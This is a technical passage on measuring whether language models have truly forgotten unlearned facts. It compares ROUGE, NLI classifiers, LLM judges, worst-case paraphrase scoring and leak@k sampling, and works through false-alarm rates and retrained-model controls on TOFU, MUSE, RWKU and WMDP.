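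On RWKU, then, the choice of questions mattered far more than the choice of scorer, so RWKU gives little support to the claim that using a judge changes which method looks best. The same may not be true of TOFU, whose reference answers are much longer.

### The worst case over many wordings

For the worst-case score, Singh and colleagues take each question i and let I_ij be 1 if the judge accepts the model's answer to wording j, and 0 otherwise. With N questions and m wordings,

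worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × sum over i of [max over j of I_ij]

A fact counts as remembered if even one answer is accepted, so adding wordings cannot lower the score.

They tested this on their own dataset, Less Prominent Facts, which has 100 forget-set questions about five historical events. One of the questions is who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials. Three small language models each wrote five paraphrases of every question. The evaluator asked each of the 15 paraphrases once on its own and once after three random questions from the retain set, for 30 attempts per fact.

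The effect was large for RMU, a method that changes the model's internal activations. After a short training run on the original wording only, RMU's accuracy was 10 percent on single questions but 46 percent over the paraphrases. Adding the versions with retain-set questions brought the total rise to 43 percentage points. The original model's accuracy also rose, from 46 to 72 percent with the paraphrases. RMU therefore appears to have left about a fifth of what the original model could answer when measured with single questions (10 out of 46), but nearly two thirds when measured with the paraphrases (46 out of 72). Longer training brought RMU's worst-case accuracy down to 19 percent.

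Some of the rise could come from errors by the judge. If it wrongly accepted 1 percent of harmless answers, and its errors were independent, 30 attempts would give a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm per question. JensUn's worst-case accuracy was zero, however, so the judge gave no false alarms in 3,000 attempts, and its error rate on such outputs is probably below 0.1 percent. Gradient ascent, which had reduced the model to gibberish, also scored zero, so the judge clearly handles gibberish better than the NLI classifiers, which do badly on it. But RMU's fluent wrong answers may be harder to reject than refusals and gibberish. Since one accepted answer per question is enough to raise the score, a person could check the whole result by reading at most 100 answers.

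A useful model and a ruined one can both score zero, so Singh and colleagues also have an LLM compare each unlearned model's replies to ordinary instructions with the original model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the unlearned model wins, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means equal quality. JensUn scored 0.48 and gradient ascent scored 0.

The questions have to be hard to guess. Some TOFU questions need only a yes or no, such as whether an invented author has received international recognition. Singh and colleagues point out that a model guessing at random would probably get such a question right on at least one paraphrase. With 15 independent guesses, at least one correct answer is practically certain. Their own questions ask for specific names, dates and places.

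On the retain set, they average over the wordings instead of taking the worst case. *Learning What to Forget* does the same because a paraphrased question can draw out a different but equally valid wording of the answer. It also claims that a low worst-case score certifies that no paraphrase recovers the forgotten content, but the score covers only the paraphrases that the evaluator tried. More varied prompts may not add much, though. When Singh and colleagues also used fill-in-the-blank questions and hints, the result rose by one point for one method and stayed the same for the others.

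Even a thorough set of questions can't show that the knowledge is gone. A model unlearned with gradient difference scored only 2 percent in the worst case on Less Prominent Facts, but 51 percent after Singh and colleagues fine-tuned it on unrelated facts. The fine-tuning didn't include the forgotten answers, so most of them must still have been stored in the model, though no scorer could have found them in its earlier outputs.

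### Judges that choose between answers

A judge doesn't have to answer yes or no. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, show GPT-4o a TOFU output and ask which of several candidate answers is most similar to it in meaning. The candidates are the reference, a retrained model's answer and some of TOFU's stored wrong answers. Three scores follow from the choice:

- Forgetting is the share of forget-set questions for which the judge does not choose the reference.
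- Recovery is the share of forget-set questions for which it chooses the retrained model's answer.
- Retention is the share of retain-set questions for which it chooses either of those two.

Rezaei and colleagues introduced these scores to avoid the filler problem in ROUGE and answer probability. In their example from the forget set, the unlearned and retrained models both keep the format of the reference but get the fact wrong. ROUGE-L makes this look like a failure to forget. The judge's scores reflect both the factual error and the matching content of the two models' answers.

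The recovery score measures whether the model behaves as if it had never seen the data, which a yes/no judge misses. However, it requires a retrained model, and it penalizes refusals even though a refusal protects the person concerned at least as well as a wrong guess.

Refusals are a problem for the forgetting score too. "I'm not certain about that" resembles none of the candidates, but GPT-4o still has to choose one. If the candidates include all five of TOFU's wrong answers, a judge that picked at random would choose the reference one time in seven and report 86 percent forgetting. The choice is also arbitrary when two candidates mean the same thing. If the retrained model guesses yes and the reference is yes, a judge that chooses the reference records a false leak. A "none of these" option would fix the first problem, and the evaluator could fix the second by leaving out questions the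 retrained model gets right.

Another way to improve on a single verdict is to ask several models. *What the 'Spotless' Mind Remembers* uses a panel of judges aligned with human readers. If three judges each get 10 percent of answers wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 percent. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because an answer that is ambiguous for one judge tends to be ambiguous for the others. A majority vote also doesn't correct errors that all three judges share, such as accepting vague answers.

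### When a cheap metric is enough

Many evaluations may not need an LLM judge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which studies how unlearned knowledge returns after further training, compares keyword matching, embedding similarity and an LLM judge. The three agreed almost perfectly, and the judge's scores had correlations of 0.992 and 0.997 with those of the other two methods.

The RWKU results of Singh and colleagues support the same conclusion. Calculated from their published scores for the four methods in the table above and both types of question, the correlation between ROUGE and the judge's verdicts on the original questions is 0.97. This is surprisingly high, given how badly ROUGE did on their individual examples.

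Average scores can correlate closely with the true rates even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose three methods leak on 80, 40 and 10 percent of questions, and a keyword search misses 30 percent of the leaks from each. The measured rates will be 56, 28 and 7 percent. Their correlation with the true rates is 1 and they rank the methods correctly, but each is too low. A researcher could therefore use the keyword search to choose between the methods, but a company using it to report how often its model reveals private data would understate the rate by 30 percent.

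The example works because the search misses the same share of leaks from every method. But some methods change the wording more than others, so high correlations in one study may not hold for a new unlearning method.

Such differences are less likely when the target is short and distinctive. There are few ways to reveal that the first person executed at Salem was Bridget Bishop without writing "Bishop", and a wrong answer is unlikely to contain the name. Numbers need a little more care. Another answer in Less Prominent Facts is "73s", the time after which the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, and a search for that string would miss "73 seconds" and "a minute and 13 seconds". A profession or a family situation is much harder to cover with keywords. The cut-off for a word-overlap score is also hard to transfer. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* notes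 that the common ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 may not suit every dataset and model, because some references are very brief and some models are wordier.

Averages can also disagree, as research on hallucination detection shows. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates methods for detecting hallucinations. Scoring a detector requires knowing which answers are false, and researchers had often used ROUGE to decide this. When an LLM judge decided instead, many detectors did much worse, and eRank's performance fell by 30.6 and 36.4 percent. Across detectors and datasets, scores under ROUGE and under the judge had a correlation of only 0.55. The paper suggests that researchers may have unintentionally tuned their detectors to word overlap. The same could happen in unlearning if developers use ROUGE to choose learning rates and stopping points, since this favours settings that change the wording.

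A sensible compromise is to run the metric that needs less compute on all outputs and the judge on a sample from each unlearning method. If the two give similar leak rates for every method, the simpler metric is probably good enough for that set of questions.

### NLI classifiers and LLM judges compared

The evaluator has more reason to pay for a semantic scorer when the facts are easy to reword. The main practical differences between the two kinds are these:

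| | NLI classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the question | evaluator can add it to both texts, but the label still concerns the whole reference | judge can ignore parts of the reference that the question didn't ask for |
| Cost | small, on the evaluator's own computer | a fee per request, or hardware for a large model |
| Repeatability | same input gives practically the same probabilities | verdicts can change between runs |
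| Changes of version | none, if the evaluator keeps the file | a provider can update or withdraw the model |
| Choices that affect the result | direction of entailment, cut-off | wording of the rules, examples, answer format |

The judge's most important advantage on TOFU is probably that it uses the question, so nobody has to split the long references into claims first.

Cost becomes a problem when an evaluator tests many wordings and many models. One worst-case evaluation on Less Prominent Facts needs 3,000 verdicts for the forget set alone. Singh and colleagues tested 22 versions of four methods, varying one training setting, which comes to 66,000 verdicts. They left out the fill-in-the-blank questions and hints partly to save calls to the judge, and in the first version of the paper they based many win rates on only 100 samples because of the cost. An NLI classifier could score tens of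 thousands of answers without fees, so the evaluator could spend more on asking questions. But a classifier that gives more false alarms would be less suited to a worst-case test, where a single false alarm is enough to count a forgotten fact as leaked.

Unlike classifiers, LLM judges can also fail to give a usable verdict. On RWKU, Gemini gave an answer other than yes or no, or the request failed, for a little over 1 percent of samples. Singh and colleagues removed the affected samples, about 1.5 percent in all, from every comparison. Removing them hardly matters if the failures are random, but it could matter for rare leaks if the judge fails more often on strange outputs. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* reduces such failures by asking GPT-4o-mini to put its 0-to-100 rating between fixed tags and giving it an example.

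A rating again requires a cut-off. The same paper describes earlier work that counted answers rated above 70 as correct, and an evaluator who used 50 instead might report a different leak rate for the same outputs. Yes/no prompts avoid the number, but their rules still set a threshold for a correct answer, less visibly. If Singh and colleagues' prompt required first names as well as last names, some yes verdicts would become no, and the model would appear to have forgotten more.

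A judge's good results on one task are weak evidence that it will do well on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared LLM verdicts with human annotations on 20 evaluation tasks. GPT-4o's agreement with people ranged from slightly below zero on some datasets to above 0.8 on others. Newer judges are likely to do better, and checking an answer against a reference is easier than many of those tasks. Still, an evaluator should test the judge on outputs from the unlearned models being evaluated, and retest after changing the judge or its prompt.

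Version changes in the judge model are the hardest problem to avoid. Singh and colleagues name the exact judge they used, a September 2025 preview release of Gemini-2.5-Flash, but others can repeat their scoring only while the provider offers that release. If evaluators publish the outputs along with the scores, others can rescore them with a new judge and find out whether a lower leak rate comes from better unlearning or from a different judge.

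## Scoring many sampled answers with leak@k

Singh and colleagues searched for leaks by rewording the question, but an evaluator can also keep the question fixed and sample many answers. This is closer to how people use chatbots, which usually sample their replies instead of decoding greedily. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, had already argued that greedy decoding does not capture a model's whole output distribution. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, went further and scored the most revealing of k sampled answers. Their paper was posted in November 2025 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

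One of their examples shows why a single answer can mislead. A model had unlearned the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. It gave "4" a probability of only 0.18 after the pound sign, but once it sampled the "4", the rest of the price became much more likely, and the final digit had a probability of 0.86. These figures come from just two leaking outputs, but the mechanism is plausible. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it never produces the "4" and misses the rest of the price, which the model still remembers.

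### From samples to a score

Leak@k needs a base metric that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. If S_1, …, S_k are the scores of k independently sampled answers to a question, then

leak@k = expected value of max(S_1, …, S_k)

and the result for a model is the average over all questions. To estimate it, Reisizadeh and colleagues sample n answers per question, with n larger than k, and sort the scores from lowest (s_1) to highest (s_n). Slightly rearranged, their estimator is

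estimated leak@k = sum over j from k to n of s_j × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those groups in which s_j is the highest score.

Suppose four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and k is 2. There are six pairs of answers. The highest score is 0.2 in one pair, 0.3 in two and 0.9 in three, so the leak@2 estimate is (0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.9) / 6, or 0.58. The average of the four scores, which is also leak@1, is 0.375.

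With a yes/no metric, the formula reduces to 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of answers the metric flags as leaks. If the metric flags 2 of 200 answers, the estimate is 1 percent for k = 1, 30 percent for k = 32 and 87 percent for k = 128.

An evaluator could sample k answers and take the highest score, which is also correct on average but noisier. Reisizadeh and colleagues use n = 200. When they repeated the whole measurement 25 times for one model, the standard deviation was 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128, so random sampling hardly affected the result. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal errors in the base metric, because the same classifier will make the same kinds of mistakes each time.

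### Choosing the base metric

Leak@k can use ROUGE-L, cosine similarity, the Entailment Score, multiple-choice accuracy or an LLM judge. Reisizadeh and colleagues choose a different scoring method for each benchmark. One benchmark is the biology section of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

| Benchmark | Base metric | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
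| TOFU | Entailment Score, and GPT-4o-mini as a yes/no judge | references are full sentences, but only a small part is secret |
| MUSE, news | ROUGE-L recall | references are a few keywords, and recall gives credit for partial answers |
| WMDP | accuracy, and o3-mini as a judge with grades from 1 to 3 | a model can pick a wrong option and still reveal the right answer in its explanation |

They don't use cosine similarity for any of the three. For MUSE, they object that a long output can resemble a short reference even if it lacks the keywords.

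Two single answers from TOFU illustrate their choice there. The ROUGE-L figure for the second is calculated from the printed texts.

| Output | Leak? | ROUGE-L recall | Cosine similarity | Entailment Score | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen Montenegro writes in the genre of fantasy (it is historical fiction) | no | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Yun-Hwa is a proud member of the LGBTQ+ community, with added detail | yes | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |

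ROUGE-L and cosine similarity barely distinguish the two, and taking a maximum makes this worse. If a model sampled all six of the earlier outputs about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the highest ROUGE-L recall would be 0.86, from the answer that gets both jobs wrong. With long references, the maximum ROUGE-L score selects the answer closest in wording to the reference instead of the most revealing one, as intended.

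### How the scores grow with k

The table gives results at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that sets priorities between forgetting and retaining, LoUK is meant to need less computation, and PMC trains the model on its own preferred answers. RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, which they combined with gradient difference on TOFU and with NPO on MUSE.

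| Model | TOFU, Entailment Score: k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 128 | MUSE, ROUGE-L: k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Retrained | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
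| LoUK | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| PMC | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 | – | – | – |
| RULE | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Leak@k rises steeply with k under both lexical and semantic metrics. NPO looks worse than gradient difference on MUSE at k = 32 and better on TOFU, but the benchmarks and models differ as well as the metrics, so this reversal can't be attributed to the scoring. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report both lexical and semantic leak@k on the same benchmark. On TOFU they compare two semantic metrics, an LLM judge and the Entailment Score, which show much the same pattern.

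They conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the second row of the table casts doubt on that. The retrained model never saw the facts, yet at k = 128 the classifier finds a leak on 62 percent of the questions. BLUR-NPO, LoUK, PMC and RULE all score lower. A retrained model is the usual standard for perfect forgetting, so the table gives no evidence that these four methods left any of the facts in the model, although it shows that gradient difference and NPO probably did.

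The results also depend on the sampling settings, mainly temperature and top-p. Top-p limits the choice at each step to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With p = 0.2, the scores on TOFU hardly rose with k even at temperature 1, because the model kept giving nearly the same answer. With p = 1, they rose even at temperature 0.2. Leak@k scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same k, temperature and top-p.

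Reisizadeh and colleagues prefer the maximum to the average because an average can hide new leaks. NPO's average Entailment Score barely changed between greedy decoding (19.0 percent) and sampling (20.5 percent), because two larger shifts offset each other. On questions where the greedy answer had been harmless, the share of answers the classifier flagged rose from 0 to 10.7 percent, while on the other questions it fell from 100 to 62.4 percent.

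That is a good argument against averages but weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the retrained model has no hidden knowledge and shows almost the same effect. Its average rose from 8.3 to 16.8 percent with sampling. Even if the classifier flagged every sample on the questions it had flagged without sampling, it must also have flagged at least 9 percent of the samples on the rest.

### A maximum keeps every false alarm

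As in Singh and colleagues' worst-case test, a single false alarm is enough to count a forgotten fact as leaked. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the share of fully forgotten questions with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − f)^k

| False alarms per answer | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
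| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 12% |

A judge with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would be quite good for scoring single answers. At k = 32, however, it would report leaks on 81 percent of the questions for a model that had forgotten everything, while a judge with a 0.5 percent rate would report them on 15 percent. To keep this figure below 5 percent, the judge could wrongly flag at most about one harmless answer in 600.

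Missed leaks matter much less than false alarms. If 4 of 32 answers leak and the judge recognises each leak with a probability of 70 percent, the chance that it misses all four is under 1 percent, again assuming independent errors. Suppose judge A catches 95 percent of leaks and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless answers, while judge B catches only 70 percent but wrongly flags 0.5 percent. B is the better choice for leak@k, even though on a sample that is half leaks it agrees with human readers about 85 percent of the time and A agrees 95 percent of the time. The exception is a model that always phrases a fact in a way B doesn't recognise, since B would then miss it however often the model gave it.

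Lucky guesses accumulate with more samples, as false alarms do. RMU's accuracy on WMDP rose with k, but a model guessing at random among the four options would also get 90 percent of the questions right at least once in eight tries. Reisizadeh and colleagues also scored RMU's free-form answers with the LLM judge and again found that leakage rose under highly random sampling. This is better evidence because a free-form answer is harder to get right by chance.

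A follow-up by the same lead authors contains a result that is hard to explain by knowledge alone. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, report these percentages for TOFU:

| Model | Entailment Score, greedy | leak@64 with Entailment Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4 | 80.5 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 |

With greedy decoding, RMU leaks slightly less than NPO. Over 64 samples, it appears to leak more than the original model, which was trained on all the facts. Unlearning can't have added knowledge about the invented authors, but it may have made the model's guesses more varied, so that more of them are correct. Or it may have made the model produce damaged text, which NLI classifiers often mislabel. Reading a few dozen of the flagged answers would probably show which explanation is right.

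### Are the errors independent?

The 81 percent figure assumes that every harmless answer has the same chance of a false alarm, whatever the question, but the retrained model's results suggest otherwise. At k = 1, the classifier flagged 16.9 percent of that model's answers. If those flags were spread evenly and independently, 1 − 0.831^32, or 99.7 percent, of the questions would have at least one flag at k = 32. The actual figure is 50.8 percent, and even at k = 128 more than a third of the questions have none. The flags must be concentrated on certain questions, probably those that are easy to guess.

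For a given average rate, false alarms inflate leak@k most when they are independent and spread evenly across questions, and less when they cluster on a few. A judge that wrongly flags half the answers on one question in ten and none on the others still has an average rate of 5 percent. But at k = 32, only about 10 percent of the questions have a false flag, compared with 81 percent if the errors were independent and evenly spread. An evaluator therefore can't work out how inflated leak@k is from the average rate alone.

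Programmers face a similar problem when they have a model write code repeatedly until it passes a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks and checked them against more thorough ones. Many were wrong, and most of these false passes came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Weaker models produced more false passes, and extra attempts couldn't reduce the rate. An unlearned model is meant to be weak on the forget set, so the better the unlearning works, the larger the share of false flags will be.

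### Control runs and human review

The most useful remedy is to run the same test on a retrained model, with the same questions, k and sampling settings. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses a retrained model as a control when testing for another kind of leak, in which an outsider tries to tell from an answer's text whether the question was in the forget set.

The earlier correction for single answers, which uses the retrained model's score, also gives a rough estimate for leak@k. It assumes that the classifier detects every surviving fact in at least one of the k answers, and that false flags are equally common on questions whose facts survived and on the rest. At k = 32, the correction lowers NPO's score on TOFU from 63 percent to (0.629 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508), or 25 percent, and gradient difference's from 73 to 44 percent. The original model's corrected score is only 58 percent,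 so either the classifier misses many facts or this small model, with 1 billion parameters, never learned them.

A control run can also show that a test is too weak to use. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) requires the original model's accuracy on the forget set to exceed the retrained model's by at least 0.15. That margin was chosen for 100 questions, and a smaller one would be enough for TOFU's 400. Here, the gap in Entailment Score between the two models is 0.26 with greedy decoding, 0.12 for a single sampled answer and 0.28 at k = 32.

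If the unlearned model writes very differently from the retrained one, as a model unlearned with RMU may, someone has to read the flagged answers. With 200 samples for each of 400 questions, the classifier flagged about 16,500 of NPO's answers, but the reader only needs to draw one group of 32 answers per question and check the flagged ones until finding a real leak. For NPO, about 250 questions would have flagged answers to check.

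RULE needs a different check because its training uses this same classifier. The training samples answers from the model, finds the leaks with the classifier, and trains the model not to produce them. This may have taught the model to avoid whatever the classifier flags, including harmless guesses, which would explain why RULE scores so far below the retrained model. It may also have left leaks in wordings that the classifier doesn't recognise. The classifier flagged only about 80 of RULE's 80,000 answers on TOFU, so a person could easily read all the flagged ones, but to find the unrecognised leaks, a reader or a different judge has to look at the answers that the classifier passed.

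Human readers can't correct for lucky guesses. One MUSE question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 samples, so it must have guessed the number or learned it from something other than the forgotten articles. Any reader would rightly mark that answer correct, and only the control run shows that a model can give it without having seen the forget set.
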